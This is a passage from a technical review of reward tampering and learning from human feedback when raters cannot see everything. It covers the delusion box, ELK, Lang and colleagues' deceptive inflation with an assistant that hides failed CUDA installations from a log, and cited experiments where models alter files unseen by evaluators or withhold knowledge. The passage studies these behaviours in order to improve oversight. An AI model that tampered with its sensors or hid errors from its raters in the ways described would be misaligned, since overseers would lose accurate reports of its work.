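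Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a version of their grid in which the agent sees only four squares. The reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. A square elsewhere on the grid adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent visits it. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to small pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area, without moving a real diamond.

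This hinders the agent, because it needs its observations to find its way around. Everitt and colleagues note that this need gives the agent some reason to keep its observations accurate, but only if it shares a sensor with the reward function. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can blind that camera and still see where it is going.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study the most general form of the problem. They imagine a device, the delusion box, between the agent's sensors and an inner environment, which is the rest of the world. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program d to the box. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives d(oᵉ). At first, d leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any program.

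Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its history, weights each by a prior probability, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what a perfect maximiser would do. The reinforcement-learning version receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of the observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.

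Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least P, even if the agent would earn nothing in a world without one. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would earn the maximum reward in every world without a box. Using the box is therefore better if

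$$P>P\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box once P passes two thirds. If honest work earns 0.9, P has to pass 0.91. The agent may switch earlier, since both estimates are as unfavourable to the box as possible. The threshold is below 1 whenever honest work earns less than the maximum, so enough evidence that the box exists will always raise P above it.

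Ring and Orseau reach the same conclusion for a goal-seeking agent, which gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached the goal, halved for each step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten steps, but the box can produce the right observations in seven. Using the box is then worth at least P × 2⁻⁷, while reaching the goal without it is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box if P is greater than one eighth.

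Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that gets utility for predicting its next observation. It can program the box to show a sequence that is trivial to predict. They argue that the agent will make fewer mistakes learning that a box exists than learning exactly which environment lies behind it, so it will start using the box before it understands the world.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently. Its utility comes from ruling out hypotheses about its environment, and it can't learn what is behind the box from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent won't consistently use the box, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. Designers can't use this agent as a general solution, because an agent that only seeks knowledge has no reason to do a task such as cleaning a room.

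Ring and Orseau call these claims "statements" and support them with "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. Hibbard (2012) agrees in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments are not complete proofs. The inequality is simple algebra, but it applies to an agent that has already explored enough to give the box a high probability. A policy that learns by trial and error may never come across the box.

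The goal-seeking agent uses the box even though its utility can depend on every observation it has ever received. A longer record of observations therefore doesn't prevent this if the record omits the agent's actions. Reprogramming the box is an action, so a reward defined on complete histories, which include actions, can depend on it.

### Action-observation grounding

Everitt and Hutter consider a related danger for preprogrammed rewards, which designers write before deployment and do not update. A very capable agent might build a second set of sensors and actuators, then use it to act freely in the world and to feed the original sensors whatever the reward function scores highest.

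An agent has action-observation grounding if it searches only among policies that take its original observations and actions as input and output its original actions. It judges these policies by the observations they lead to on the original channel. The agent therefore never considers a plan that relies on information from a second camera.

Everitt and Hutter define their idealised agents to have this property, but they don't know how to guarantee it in a system that only approximates those agents. They cite a 2002 case reported by Bird and Layzell in which an optimisation process designing a radio controller found a solution outside the space its designers had in mind.

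Grounding also doesn't stop the agent from using the delusion box, because the agent operates the box through its original actions. Everitt and Hutter say that grounding only partly prevents the corruption of observations, and that observations are harder to protect than the reward function. Designers can make the agent score imagined futures with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by planning to rewrite that function. But an imagined future full of fake diamonds still gets a high score, because the reward function's input is already wrong.

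### Computing the reward from an inferred state

Hibbard addresses the delusion box by calculating utility from a model of the world that the agent learns. He gives the example of his dogs, whose happiness is one of his motives. He can't see or hear them but is confident that they are resting in the kitchen. He would avoid a delusion that stopped him from knowing how they were, even if it showed him happy dogs.

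The agent first looks for the program q that best explains its history h. It chooses the q that maximises P(h | q)ρ(q), where ρ(q) is a prior probability that favours short programs. Call the winner q₀. This program has internal states, which can represent parts of the world that the agent does not observe. If z is a possible sequence of internal states, Hibbard defines the utility of the history as

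$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

This is an average over hidden states, like the best r(o, a), but its weights depend on the whole history. The weights also depend on the agent's learned model, so the designers don't have to supply the dynamics.

In one of his two examples, the world contains a variable s that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps and is then set again at random. The agent guesses the next value of s and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. It normally observes s directly, but it can replace the observation with a value of its choice, which makes this a small delusion box.

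Hibbard's utility compares the agent's guess with s in the learned model. An agent that watches s can predict it correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 3.5/4, or 0.875. If it permanently replaces its observation, it has an even chance on every step and averages 0.5, so it does better by leaving the sensor alone. If the utility compared the guess with the observation instead, the agent could make the two match every time and average 1.

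This depends on the agent learning that s and its observation are different. Hibbard gives the agent a training period to experiment in. If it replaces the observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value comes back. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the best model needs a separate variable for s.

Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that a broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. His mechanism also relies on the world being partly unpredictable. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it has no reason to keep its sensors working or to fool them.

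Everitt and colleagues examine a broader version, in which the reward depends on the agent's belief state, meaning whatever the agent uses to summarise its history. This could be a set of probabilities over hidden states or the internal activity of a recurrent network. A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a reward on belief states can't express any goal that a reward on histories couldn't. Its advantage is that a belief state is compact and contains everything the agent uses to plan.

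The contents of an inferred state depend on how the model was trained. Training a network to predict future observations encourages it to track a hidden fact only if that fact could affect a later observation. In the grid with fake diamonds, the agent can clear its view by trying to add a fifth fake, so a good model has to track where the real diamonds are. If nobody ever lifts the rug, a model can predict every future camera image without representing the mess underneath.

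### Specifying what counts in a model nobody has seen

Hibbard acknowledges that his method requires the designers to define the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables directly. Instead, they have to write a specification and rely on an algorithm to find the part of the model that matches it. In the example, the specification is "the environment variable that is observed", and only s matches. Hibbard also imagines a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The algorithm would then have to find both John Smith and his health in the learned model.

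If the specification matches nothing, or matches several things, Hibbard says that the agent fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a match. He expects the approach to work in the physical world, where designers know much about what the agent will encounter, but he leaves the matching algorithms to other research. His examples give this expectation little support, because each has a world with only three true-or-false variables, and the designers can describe the right variable in a short phrase.

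A reward function that reads the right part of the model can also become wrong if the model keeps learning. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function reads the first number as confidence in state 1, replacing one model with the other reverses what it rewards, even though the world has not changed.

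An agent that anticipates such a change may have an incentive to prevent updates to its own model. Everitt and colleagues show that designers can remove this incentive by making the agent plan as if it will keep using its current model to choose actions. The reward function must still interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent may score highly by reaching belief states that the function misinterprets.

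### Asking the trained system what it has inferred

Another option is to train a system to report what it has inferred, in language people understand, and calculate the reward from the report. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a network that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning algorithm uses the network to search for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The network may have information about the tampering, since it needs to predict the images that follow, but the images don't show it. The problem of training the network to report such facts is known as ELK.

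The obvious approach is to train a second network, the reporter, on questions that people can answer. The reporter takes the predictor's internal activity as input and learns to give the same answers people do. Suppose cameras are monitoring a diamond, and the question is whether it is still there. The reporter could learn to translate what the predictor represents about the diamond, or it could learn to predict what a person would conclude from the images. Both methods give the right answer whenever people can tell what happened. Their answers differ when the images mislead everyone, and the training data contain no correct answers for those cases.

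Christiano, Cotra and Xu test proposed solutions with a game in which a "builder" suggests a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a situation where it would fail. They consider several ways of collecting richer training data and argue that none is sufficient. The remaining obstacle is ontology identification, or working out how the concepts in the predictor's model correspond to human ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their work, describes this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty. It is Hibbard's matching problem applied to a trained network, whose variables are unlabeled.

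ARC restricted the problem to "straightforward" questions, whose answers are unambiguous and known to the model. It then offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies. ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. It also published further approaches, each with one or two counterexamples that the author thought would break it.

In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) build language models for testing methods of elicitation. They train the models to withhold answers that their overseer doesn't appear to know and to answer normally otherwise. They argue that a useful test model must also resist attempts to extract the answers and must keep the knowledge it is withholding. A method can't be faulted for failing to find knowledge that training has erased. Their strongest model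 resists elicitation substantially better than earlier ones did, while still withholding the right answers and keeping the knowledge.

This gives researchers a harder test, but it differs from the original problem in one respect. Finke and colleagues train their models to conceal answers to questions that people ask in ordinary language. The reporter in ELK can fail without concealing anything, because it can also fit the training data by predicting human judgements. A method might therefore overcome the trained concealment and still fail to find the right concept in a network that has never had to express it in words.

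Other researchers are trying to get language models to describe what they have learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites work on training models to report their learned behaviours, giving them an alternate personality that reveals latent knowledge, and using censored language models as a natural test of methods for recovering secrets. Researchers can check a model's report against a secret they planted themselves, but a designer who wants to use such reports as a reward would need them most where no such check is possible.

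## Collecting comparisons when the rater cannot see everything

Extra inputs to a reward model help only if the comparisons contain information about them. A designer can give the model the whole history or a simulator's full state, but the model still learns to predict which of two clips a rater prefers, and the rater judges from what is on the screen. If a hidden fact never changes the rater's choices, the model cannot learn from the comparisons how much that fact matters.

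The agent, the rater and the reward model may each see something different.

| | Simulated robot | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Readings from the simulator, such as positions and velocities | The request, the web pages and files it opens, the output of its commands |
| Rater | A video clip of one to two seconds | The reply, and perhaps a log |
| Reward model | The agent's observations and actions | Whatever text the designers pass to it, from the reply alone to the full record |

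The robot column describes the set-up that Christiano and colleagues used. For language models, Lang, Foote and colleagues point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) that ChatGPT's users can click thumbs up or thumbs down without seeing the web content that the model reads. They add that OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train on those clicks. They expect raters to see a smaller share of what happens as tasks get more complex, because checking all of a model's work takes too long.

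### What the first raters could not see

The penalty for large torques, which Christiano and colleagues removed from their robotics tasks, is a simple example. The reward model received the agent's actions, so it could have represented this penalty, but raters who can't see torques would never have taught the model to apply it. Removing the penalty made the test fair, but it also means the good robotics results are for goals visible on video. Designers who care about wear on a real robot's motors would have to add the penalty back by hand.

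The raters' instructions also covered some things they couldn't see. In one task, a cart balances a pendulum and can carry it off the side of the screen. Raters could answer "can't tell", but they were instructed to prefer a visible pendulum that hadn't fallen to one they couldn't see. For Atari games, a clip that began after the agent had died counted as average play, while a clip that might contain a frame of it dying counted as bad. Such rules set what raters assume about unseen events, and the reward model learns those assumptions. When a rater answers "can't tell", the reward model's predictions for that situation rest on what it learned from other clips.

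A better-known case comes from *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 OpenAI post by Amodei, Christiano and Ray, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Lang and Forré (2025) recount in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that raters who watched the video sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. More careful raters might have made the same mistake, since the two situations can look alike from a single camera angle.

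### What standard RLHF maximises

Lang and colleagues turn this problem into a mathematical model. The policy sees the full state. The rater sees only a view of each state, and therefore a sequence of views, v, for each sequence of states, **s**. The rater still cares about the true return G(**s**), the sum of rewards on the states. Since v may be compatible with several sequences of states, the rater has a belief B(**s** | v), which gives a probability to each of them. The apparent value of v is its expected return under this belief:

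$$(BG)(v)=\sum_{\mathbf s}B(\mathbf s\mid v)\,G(\mathbf s).$$

The rater then chooses between two views according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using these expected returns in place of the true ones. A constant β sets how consistently the rater picks the view with the higher expected return.

Standard RLHF doesn't account for B. It treats every choice as a noisy comparison of true returns. Suppose that each state always produces the same view, V(**s**), and that the designers have unlimited comparisons. The choice frequencies then reveal the differences between apparent values, and the fitted return is, up to an added constant,

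$$G_{\text{obs}}(\mathbf s)=(BG)(V(\mathbf s)).$$

A policy trained on this fitted return maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the behaviour it produces, when the designers wanted it to maximise J, the average of G. It therefore maximises how good its behaviour looks to the rater. This happens even though the fitted return takes the full sequence of states as input, because the rater's choice depends on those states only through how they look. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it fits an implicit reward to the same judgements.

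J_obs and J would be equal if the rater knew which policy had produced the behaviour and reasoned perfectly about it. Such a rater could give accurate feedback without observing anything, by working out what the policy achieves on average. But real raters don't know the policy, and training keeps changing it. The best r(o, a) also depends on the policy, since its averages over hidden states are correct only for the policy that produced the data.

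Raters cannot always compensate by changing how they answer. Lang and colleagues give an example where no way of choosing would work. An agent picks one of three actions, a, b or c. The results of b and c look the same to the rater, and the result of a looks different. Action c is the best, but it occasionally produces the result of a. Whatever the raters answer, the usual results of b and c must get the same reward. If that reward is higher than the reward for a's result, the policy chooses b, which never produces a's result. If it is lower, the policy chooses a. No reward learned from these comparisons can make c score higher than both other actions.

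### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each sequence of states, Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(\mathbf s)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(\mathbf s)-G(\mathbf s)\big),\qquad E^-(\mathbf s)=\max\big(0,\;G(\mathbf s)-G_{\text{obs}}(\mathbf s)\big).$$

Averaging the overestimation and underestimation errors over a policy's behaviour gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Compared with another policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better, with a higher J_obs. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true return J, which means it gives up too much true return to make a good impression. In an example from the paper, a PhD student meets with an advisor for one hour a week and could explain the past week's work in 15 minutes. Spending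 the whole hour on it would leave the advisor better informed, but the two would have no time to plan what to do next.

Their main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each state always produces the same view. Let π* be a policy that is best under J but not under J_obs, and let π_obs be one that is best under J_obs but not under J. Compared with π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

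The proof is short. For any sequence of states, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives

$$\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

Now compare the two policies. π_obs looks better than π* and is truly worse, so J_obs − J is larger for π_obs. The left-hand side must therefore be larger as well, which gives

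$$\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}})-\bar E^+(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\bar E^-(\pi^*)-\bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big]>0.$$

At least one of the brackets must be positive. If the first is positive, the rater overestimates π_obs more, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, the rater underestimates π_obs less, which is overjustification because the true return of π_obs is also lower.

The earlier step showing that RLHF maximises J_obs depends on the condition on views. If a state can produce different views at random, the choice frequencies are averages over those views, so the designers can't use the same algebra to recover G_obs from the frequencies.

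The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions. It specifies what form a failure must take, but not how likely a failure is or how much it reduces true return. It also doesn't show that a policy intends to deceive. The definition of deception that Lang and colleagues borrow requires only that a system systematically cause false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, so a policy can be deceptive without representing the rater at all.

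Overestimation alone is also not a reliable sign that RLHF has chosen a bad action. Lang and colleagues construct one case where RLHF picks the best action even though the rater overestimates it, and another where it picks a poor action that the rater underestimates. In the second case, the best action loses because the rater can confuse it with a terrible one.

### Hiding an installation error

The paper's first worked example is a software assistant that installs Nvidia's graphics drivers and can then install CUDA, which lets other programs run calculations on the graphics chip. The rater sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the assistant can stop, install CUDA with normal logging, or install CUDA while discarding error messages. If it discards them, a successful installation still appears in the log but a failed one does not.

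Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding the failure subtracts another r, because the rater dislikes concealment. The CUDA installation succeeds with probability p. When the log shows the driver installation and nothing after it, the rater assigns probability p_H to the assistant having hidden a failure and 1 − p_H to it having stopped after the drivers.

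The two ways of installing CUDA give the same log and the same return when they succeed, so only failures matter to the choice between them. An open failure has a return of 1 − 5 = −4, and the rater can see it. A hidden failure has a true return of −4 − r, but the rater sees a log that is silent about CUDA and values it at

$$(1-p_H)\cdot 1+p_H\,(-4-r)=1-p_H(5+r).$$

Hiding the error pays if this is more than −4, which is the same as

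$$p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}.$$

If r is 1, hiding is advantageous until the rater is 83 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure. This threshold falls to 50 per cent if r is 5 and to 25 per cent if r is 15. The probability that the installation succeeds doesn't affect the threshold.

With p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 and r = 1, the average returns are as follows.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True return | Apparent return |
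|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| installs CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore selects the policy that discards errors. This policy looks better than normal logging by 1 but is actually worse by 0.5. Half the installations fail, and the rater overestimates each hidden failure by 3, so the average overestimation error is 1.5. This equals the sum of the two differences, as the proof shows it must.

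A more suspicious rater solves the problem here, but not when the installation is unlikely to succeed. Stopping has a true return of 1, and installing CUDA with normal logging has an average return of 15p − 4, where p is the chance of success, so the assistant should try only if p is above one third. Suppose p is 0.1 and the rater is 90 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure. Stopping is then the best policy, but the rater values it at −4.4 because it leaves a silent log. Installing with normal logging has a true and apparent return of −2.5, and installing with errors discarded has an apparent return of −2.86. RLHF therefore selects normal logging, and the assistant shows overjustification by attempting an installation that fails nine times out of ten, because a visible error message lets the rater see that it isn't concealing a failure.

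Making the rater less suspicious doesn't help, because the policy switches to hiding errors when suspicion falls below 83 per cent. Stopping can't earn the highest reward at any level of suspicion, because it always leaves the silent log, while an attempt with errors discarded leaves the same log if it fails and a visible success if it works.

### When needless detail wins

In the second example, the assistant installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging now records only errors, so a successful NumPy installation doesn't appear in the log. The assistant can use a "verbose" setting that produces a long report, which the rater would rather not read. A successful installation is worth 5, a failed one is worth −1, and the long report reduces the value of a success by r. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, the rater assigns probability p_D to a successful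 installation with normal logging and 1 − p_D to no attempt.

The table takes p = 0.5 and r = 1 and leaves out what Python itself is worth.

| After installing Python, the assistant | True return | Apparent return if p_D = 0.1 | Apparent return if p_D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| installs NumPy with normal logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| installs NumPy with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

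RLHF selects the policy that produces the long report when the rater is sceptical and doubts that silence means success. The trusting rater assumes that silence does mean success, so RLHF selects a policy that doesn't try to install NumPy. Verbose logging beats stopping when p(5 − r) − (1 − p) > 5p_D, which here means p_D is below 0.3.

Normal logging is the best policy, but it always looks worse than stopping as long as installations can fail. When an installation succeeds, the log is the same as if the assistant had stopped, and when it fails, the log contains an error. The trusting rater overestimates the policy that stops and would also have slightly underestimated normal logging.

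Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by training policies on the choices of a simulated rater while varying r and the rater's belief. The CUDA results matched the predictions exactly. The NumPy results did too, except in four settings where the policy used verbose logging although the theory predicted that it would stop.

### If the designers know what the rater believes

Standard RLHF fails in these examples partly because it relies on the wrong model of how the rater chooses. If the designers knew B, they could look for a reward whose returns, averaged under B, reproduce the choices. Lang and colleagues work out how much the designers could learn about the true return this way.

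Two return functions lead to the same choices if their apparent values differ only by a constant. The designers can therefore add to G any function G′ for which BG′ = 0, meaning that its gains and losses cancel under the rater's belief for every possible view. The set of all such functions is the kernel of B. But G′ must also be a return that some reward on states can produce. If Γ is the operation that turns rewards into returns, the image of Γ is the set of all returns that rewards can produce. What remains undetermined, which Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity, is the overlap between the two sets:

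$$\ker B\,\cap\,\operatorname{im}\Gamma.$$

The comparisons determine G up to a constant if and only if this overlap contains only zero (Theorem 5.2). If the rater sees everything, the kernel contains only zero, so the ambiguity disappears.

In the CUDA example, a success with normal logging and a success with errors discarded produce the same log. Suppose the rater thinks the two are equally likely. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but rewards of −10 for normal logging and 30 for discarding errors have the same average, so they predict every comparison as well as the true ones do. An agent trained on these wrong rewards would hide errors. Neither a correct model of the rater nor any number of further comparisons would rule the wrong rewards out.

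The NumPy example has no ambiguity because the return is a sum of rewards. Only the log that shows nothing after Python is installed is ambiguous, so G′ must be zero for every other sequence. Write s, i, l and e for the changes in the reward for the starting state, for having installed Python, for a failed NumPy installation and for having finished. Doing nothing gives s + 3e = 0. Trying NumPy before Python, which fails, gives s + l + 2e = 0. Installing Python and then failing with NumPy gives s + i + l + e = 0. The first two equations give l = e, so the third becomes s + i + 2e = 0. This sum is the change in the return for stopping after Python. The change for a quiet success must cancel it, so that is zero too. If the return could be any function of the whole sequence, the changes for different sequences would be unrelated and the ambiguity would remain. An assumption that prevents a reward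 from expressing some goals can therefore make the reward easier to learn.

As a proof of concept, Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated rater's choices, with and without the correct B, in four settings with r = 1.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | With B modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | Discards errors | Discards errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | Normal logging | Stops | Stops |
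| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_D = 0.9 | Stops | Normal logging | Normal logging |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_D = 0.1 | Verbose logging | Normal logging | Normal logging |

Modelling B gave the best policy in three of the four settings. Lang and colleagues attribute the failure in the first setting to the ambiguity. Normal logging beats discarding errors there by only 0.5, so a small error in the fitted reward is enough to reverse the order. The second setting also has an ambiguity, and they attribute its success to luck. The theory guaranteed the result only in the two NumPy settings. In another example, some of the returns that fit the choices lead to even worse policies than standard RLHF does, so knowing B does not guarantee an improvement.

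B is even harder to obtain. It assigns a probability to every possible sequence of states given each possible view, and it may differ between raters. The designers could derive B by assuming that raters reason perfectly, but they would then have to specify what each rater expects the policy to do. They could also try to learn B from data. If there is no ambiguity, B need not be exact, since Theorem 5.4 shows that a small enough error in B leads to a proportionally small error in the inferred return. But the constant of proportionality can be very large when B comes close to leaving an ambiguity.

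The theory also assumes that raters compute an expected return and choose noisily but without bias. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic, and they expect practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones in their model.

### Beliefs about features

In their follow-up, Lang and Forré suggest that a person watching a robot thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball, rather than probabilities over complete sequences of states. Each trajectory has a list of true feature strengths, λ, and the rater forms a list of believed strengths, ε, from what they see. The rater attaches a value R to each feature. The true return is the sum of λ times R over all features, and the rater's score is the same sum with ε in place of λ. Since ε can be wrong even when the rater sees the whole trajectory, this model also covers raters who lack the skill to judge, such as someone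 who can read every line of a proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

Suppose the only features in the robot hand example are "holding the ball" and "near the ball". In one clip, the hand is near the ball but not holding it, so the true feature strengths are (0, 1). The camera angle makes the hand appear to hold the ball, so the rater believes the strengths are (1, 1) and gives a score of 5. In a second clip, the hand is visibly beside the ball, and the rater correctly believes the strengths are (0, 1) and gives a score of 1. Being near the ball is therefore worth 1, and holding it is worth 4. Designers who know what the rater believed can now give the first trajectory its correct value of 1, even though the rater scored it 5.

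With only the first clip, they would know that the two features are worth 5 together but not how much each is worth. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the true feature strengths of every possible trajectory are a linear combination of the beliefs that the various views produce. Raters can be wrong about many views as long as their beliefs vary enough to separate the features. Prior knowledge of R can also reduce the ambiguity, such as knowing that the rater's values don't depend on some symmetry of the environment. The main theory assumes that raters can report exact scores, and an appendix covers comparisons in a special case.

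Designers don't have a list of the rater's features either. Lang and Forré therefore require only a model that can represent every return and every pattern of feedback that the true belief model allows. A model with different features is sufficient if a linear map translates them into the rater's features consistently with the rater's beliefs. They propose building such a model from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, because interpretability researchers have found linear maps from the internal activity of language models to features that people can understand. Lang and Forré describe the proposal as preliminary and hope that others will test it. It would depend on whether a network's concepts correspond to the rater's, a question that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* left open.

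### Evidence from trained systems

Two experiments from 2024 fit this account. Lang and Forré report that Cloud and colleagues trained a policy with a simulated overseer that couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. The policy learned to approach the ghost. Denison and colleagues observed a language model altering a file without a simulated evaluator's knowledge, and the evaluator then wrongly concluded that the model had completed a checklist. In both cases the experimenters decided what the overseer could see, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs with real raters.

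*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) used human evaluators. According to Lang and Forré's summary, the models misled people with limited time or competence into overrating answers to questions and programming tasks. Lang and colleagues count this as deceptive inflation. But the evaluators struggled at least partly because they couldn't check the work properly in the time they had, and showing them more of it might not have helped. The feature model describes their situation better than a model of hidden states does.

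### What a designer can do

The simplest remedy is to show raters more, and a small addition may be enough. In the CUDA example, if the log included the assistant's command, the rater could see when the assistant had discarded errors, and hiding them would no longer be rewarded. In the NumPy example, a one-line confirmation would serve the same purpose as the long report. To find such additions, designers can repeat the search for situations that look alike, this time to the rater rather than the agent, and then add the smallest detail that distinguishes each pair.

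Sometimes the evidence is too long or too technical for a short addition to be enough. Designers can then show raters only trajectories that the raters can judge, and rely on the reward model to extend those judgements to harder ones. Lang and Forré mention this approach, known as easy-to-hard generalisation. It can fail because several rules may fit the easy cases but give different results on the hard ones.

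Another option is to inspect some trajectories in full and judge the rest from the cheap view. Lang and colleagues cite Mallen and Belrose (2024), *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, as work on finding the best balance. The CUDA example gives a rough idea of how much inspection might be necessary. Suppose that inspectors examine a random share f of trajectories and score them at their true value, and that the reward for a trajectory is the average of the scores it would get with and without inspection. A hidden failure then earns

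$$1-(5+r)\big[f+(1-f)\,p_H\big],$$

and hiding stops paying when the expression in square brackets is more than 5/(5 + r). With r = 1 and p_H = 0.5, f has to be above two thirds. If uninspected raters suspect nothing, it has to be above five sixths.

Inspectors could instead penalise concealment more heavily. With r = 15 and unsuspecting raters, inspecting just over a quarter of trajectories would be enough. But if the raters are suspicious and know about the penalty, a heavier penalty also lowers their scores for an assistant that honestly stopped, which encourages overjustification. Inspection also counteracts overjustification. In the case where p was 0.1 and the rater was 90 per cent suspicious, stopping looks best once inspectors examine a little over 35 per cent of trajectories.

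All of this holds only if the reward model's input includes what the inspectors found, or at least the command the assistant ran. If the reward model receives only the log, it has to give the same reward to a hidden failure and an honest stop. Inspections would then correct only the average reward for silent logs, and that average would be wrong again as soon as the policy changed.

Designers can also audit the process with trajectories whose outcomes they already know. In a test environment, they can make one installation fail with its errors discarded, make another fail openly, and have the assistant stop without trying. The hidden failure and the stop without trying leave identical logs, so raters can't tell them apart, but a reward model that receives the commands as input should. If it doesn't give the hidden failure a lower reward, it hasn't learned to penalise concealment.

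The more useful comparison is between the silent log and the open failure. If raters prefer the silent log more than half the time, training rewards hiding errors, and designers can learn this without estimating p_H or r. With p_H = 0.5, r = 1 and β = 1, the apparent return is −2 for the silent log and −4 for the open failure, so raters would prefer the silent log 88 per cent of the time. The audit is worth repeating during training because raters may become more or less suspicious, and the policy may find ways of hiding failures that the first test cases didn't include.

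## What comparisons determine about the reward

Even if raters see everything that matters, unlimited comparisons don't fully determine the reward, because many different reward functions predict the same choices.

### Returns, up to a constant

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out which reward functions these are. They assume that the states are fully visible, that the rater compares whole trajectories beginning at an initial state, and that the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They also assume that each comparison is repeated enough times to reveal the exact probability of each choice.

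Let P be the probability that the rater prefers a trajectory ξ to some fixed trajectory ξ₀. The formula gives

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=G(\xi)-G(\xi_0),$$

so the choices fix every return, apart from the constant G(ξ₀). They do not fix the reward for each step. Take any function Φ of the state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. When the steps are added up, every Φ cancels except the one for the starting state:

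$$G'(\xi)=\sum_t\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=G(\xi)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If Φ is the same in all starting states, potential shaping changes every return by the same amount and so affects no comparison.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering a parcel to a desk. A second reward function gives it 4 for entering the desk's room, subtracts the 4 if it leaves or runs out of time there, and gives it 6 for the delivery. Without discounting, a delivery earns a total of 10 and a failure earns 0 under both functions, so designers cannot tell from the learned rewards whether the raters cared about entering the room. The robot's best policy is the same under both functions, because potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

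Skalse and colleagues prove that raters' choices determine the reward for every possible step if the raters compare fragments of every length from every possible state, including a single step against no steps at all. Christiano and colleagues' experiments used clips of a fixed length for each task, so the comparisons provide less information about the reward. A bonus for entering the room would affect the comparisons, since some clips start outside the room and end inside it. But adding a constant c to the reward for every step raises the total of every k-step clip by kc, so the comparisons stay the same.

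All of this depends on raters making mistakes at exactly the rate the formula predicts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of gaining w and losing 10. It should gamble only if w is more than 10. A rater who never makes mistakes prefers the gain to the safe option and the safe option to the loss, whatever w is, so comparisons of outcomes don't show whether the gamble is worth taking.

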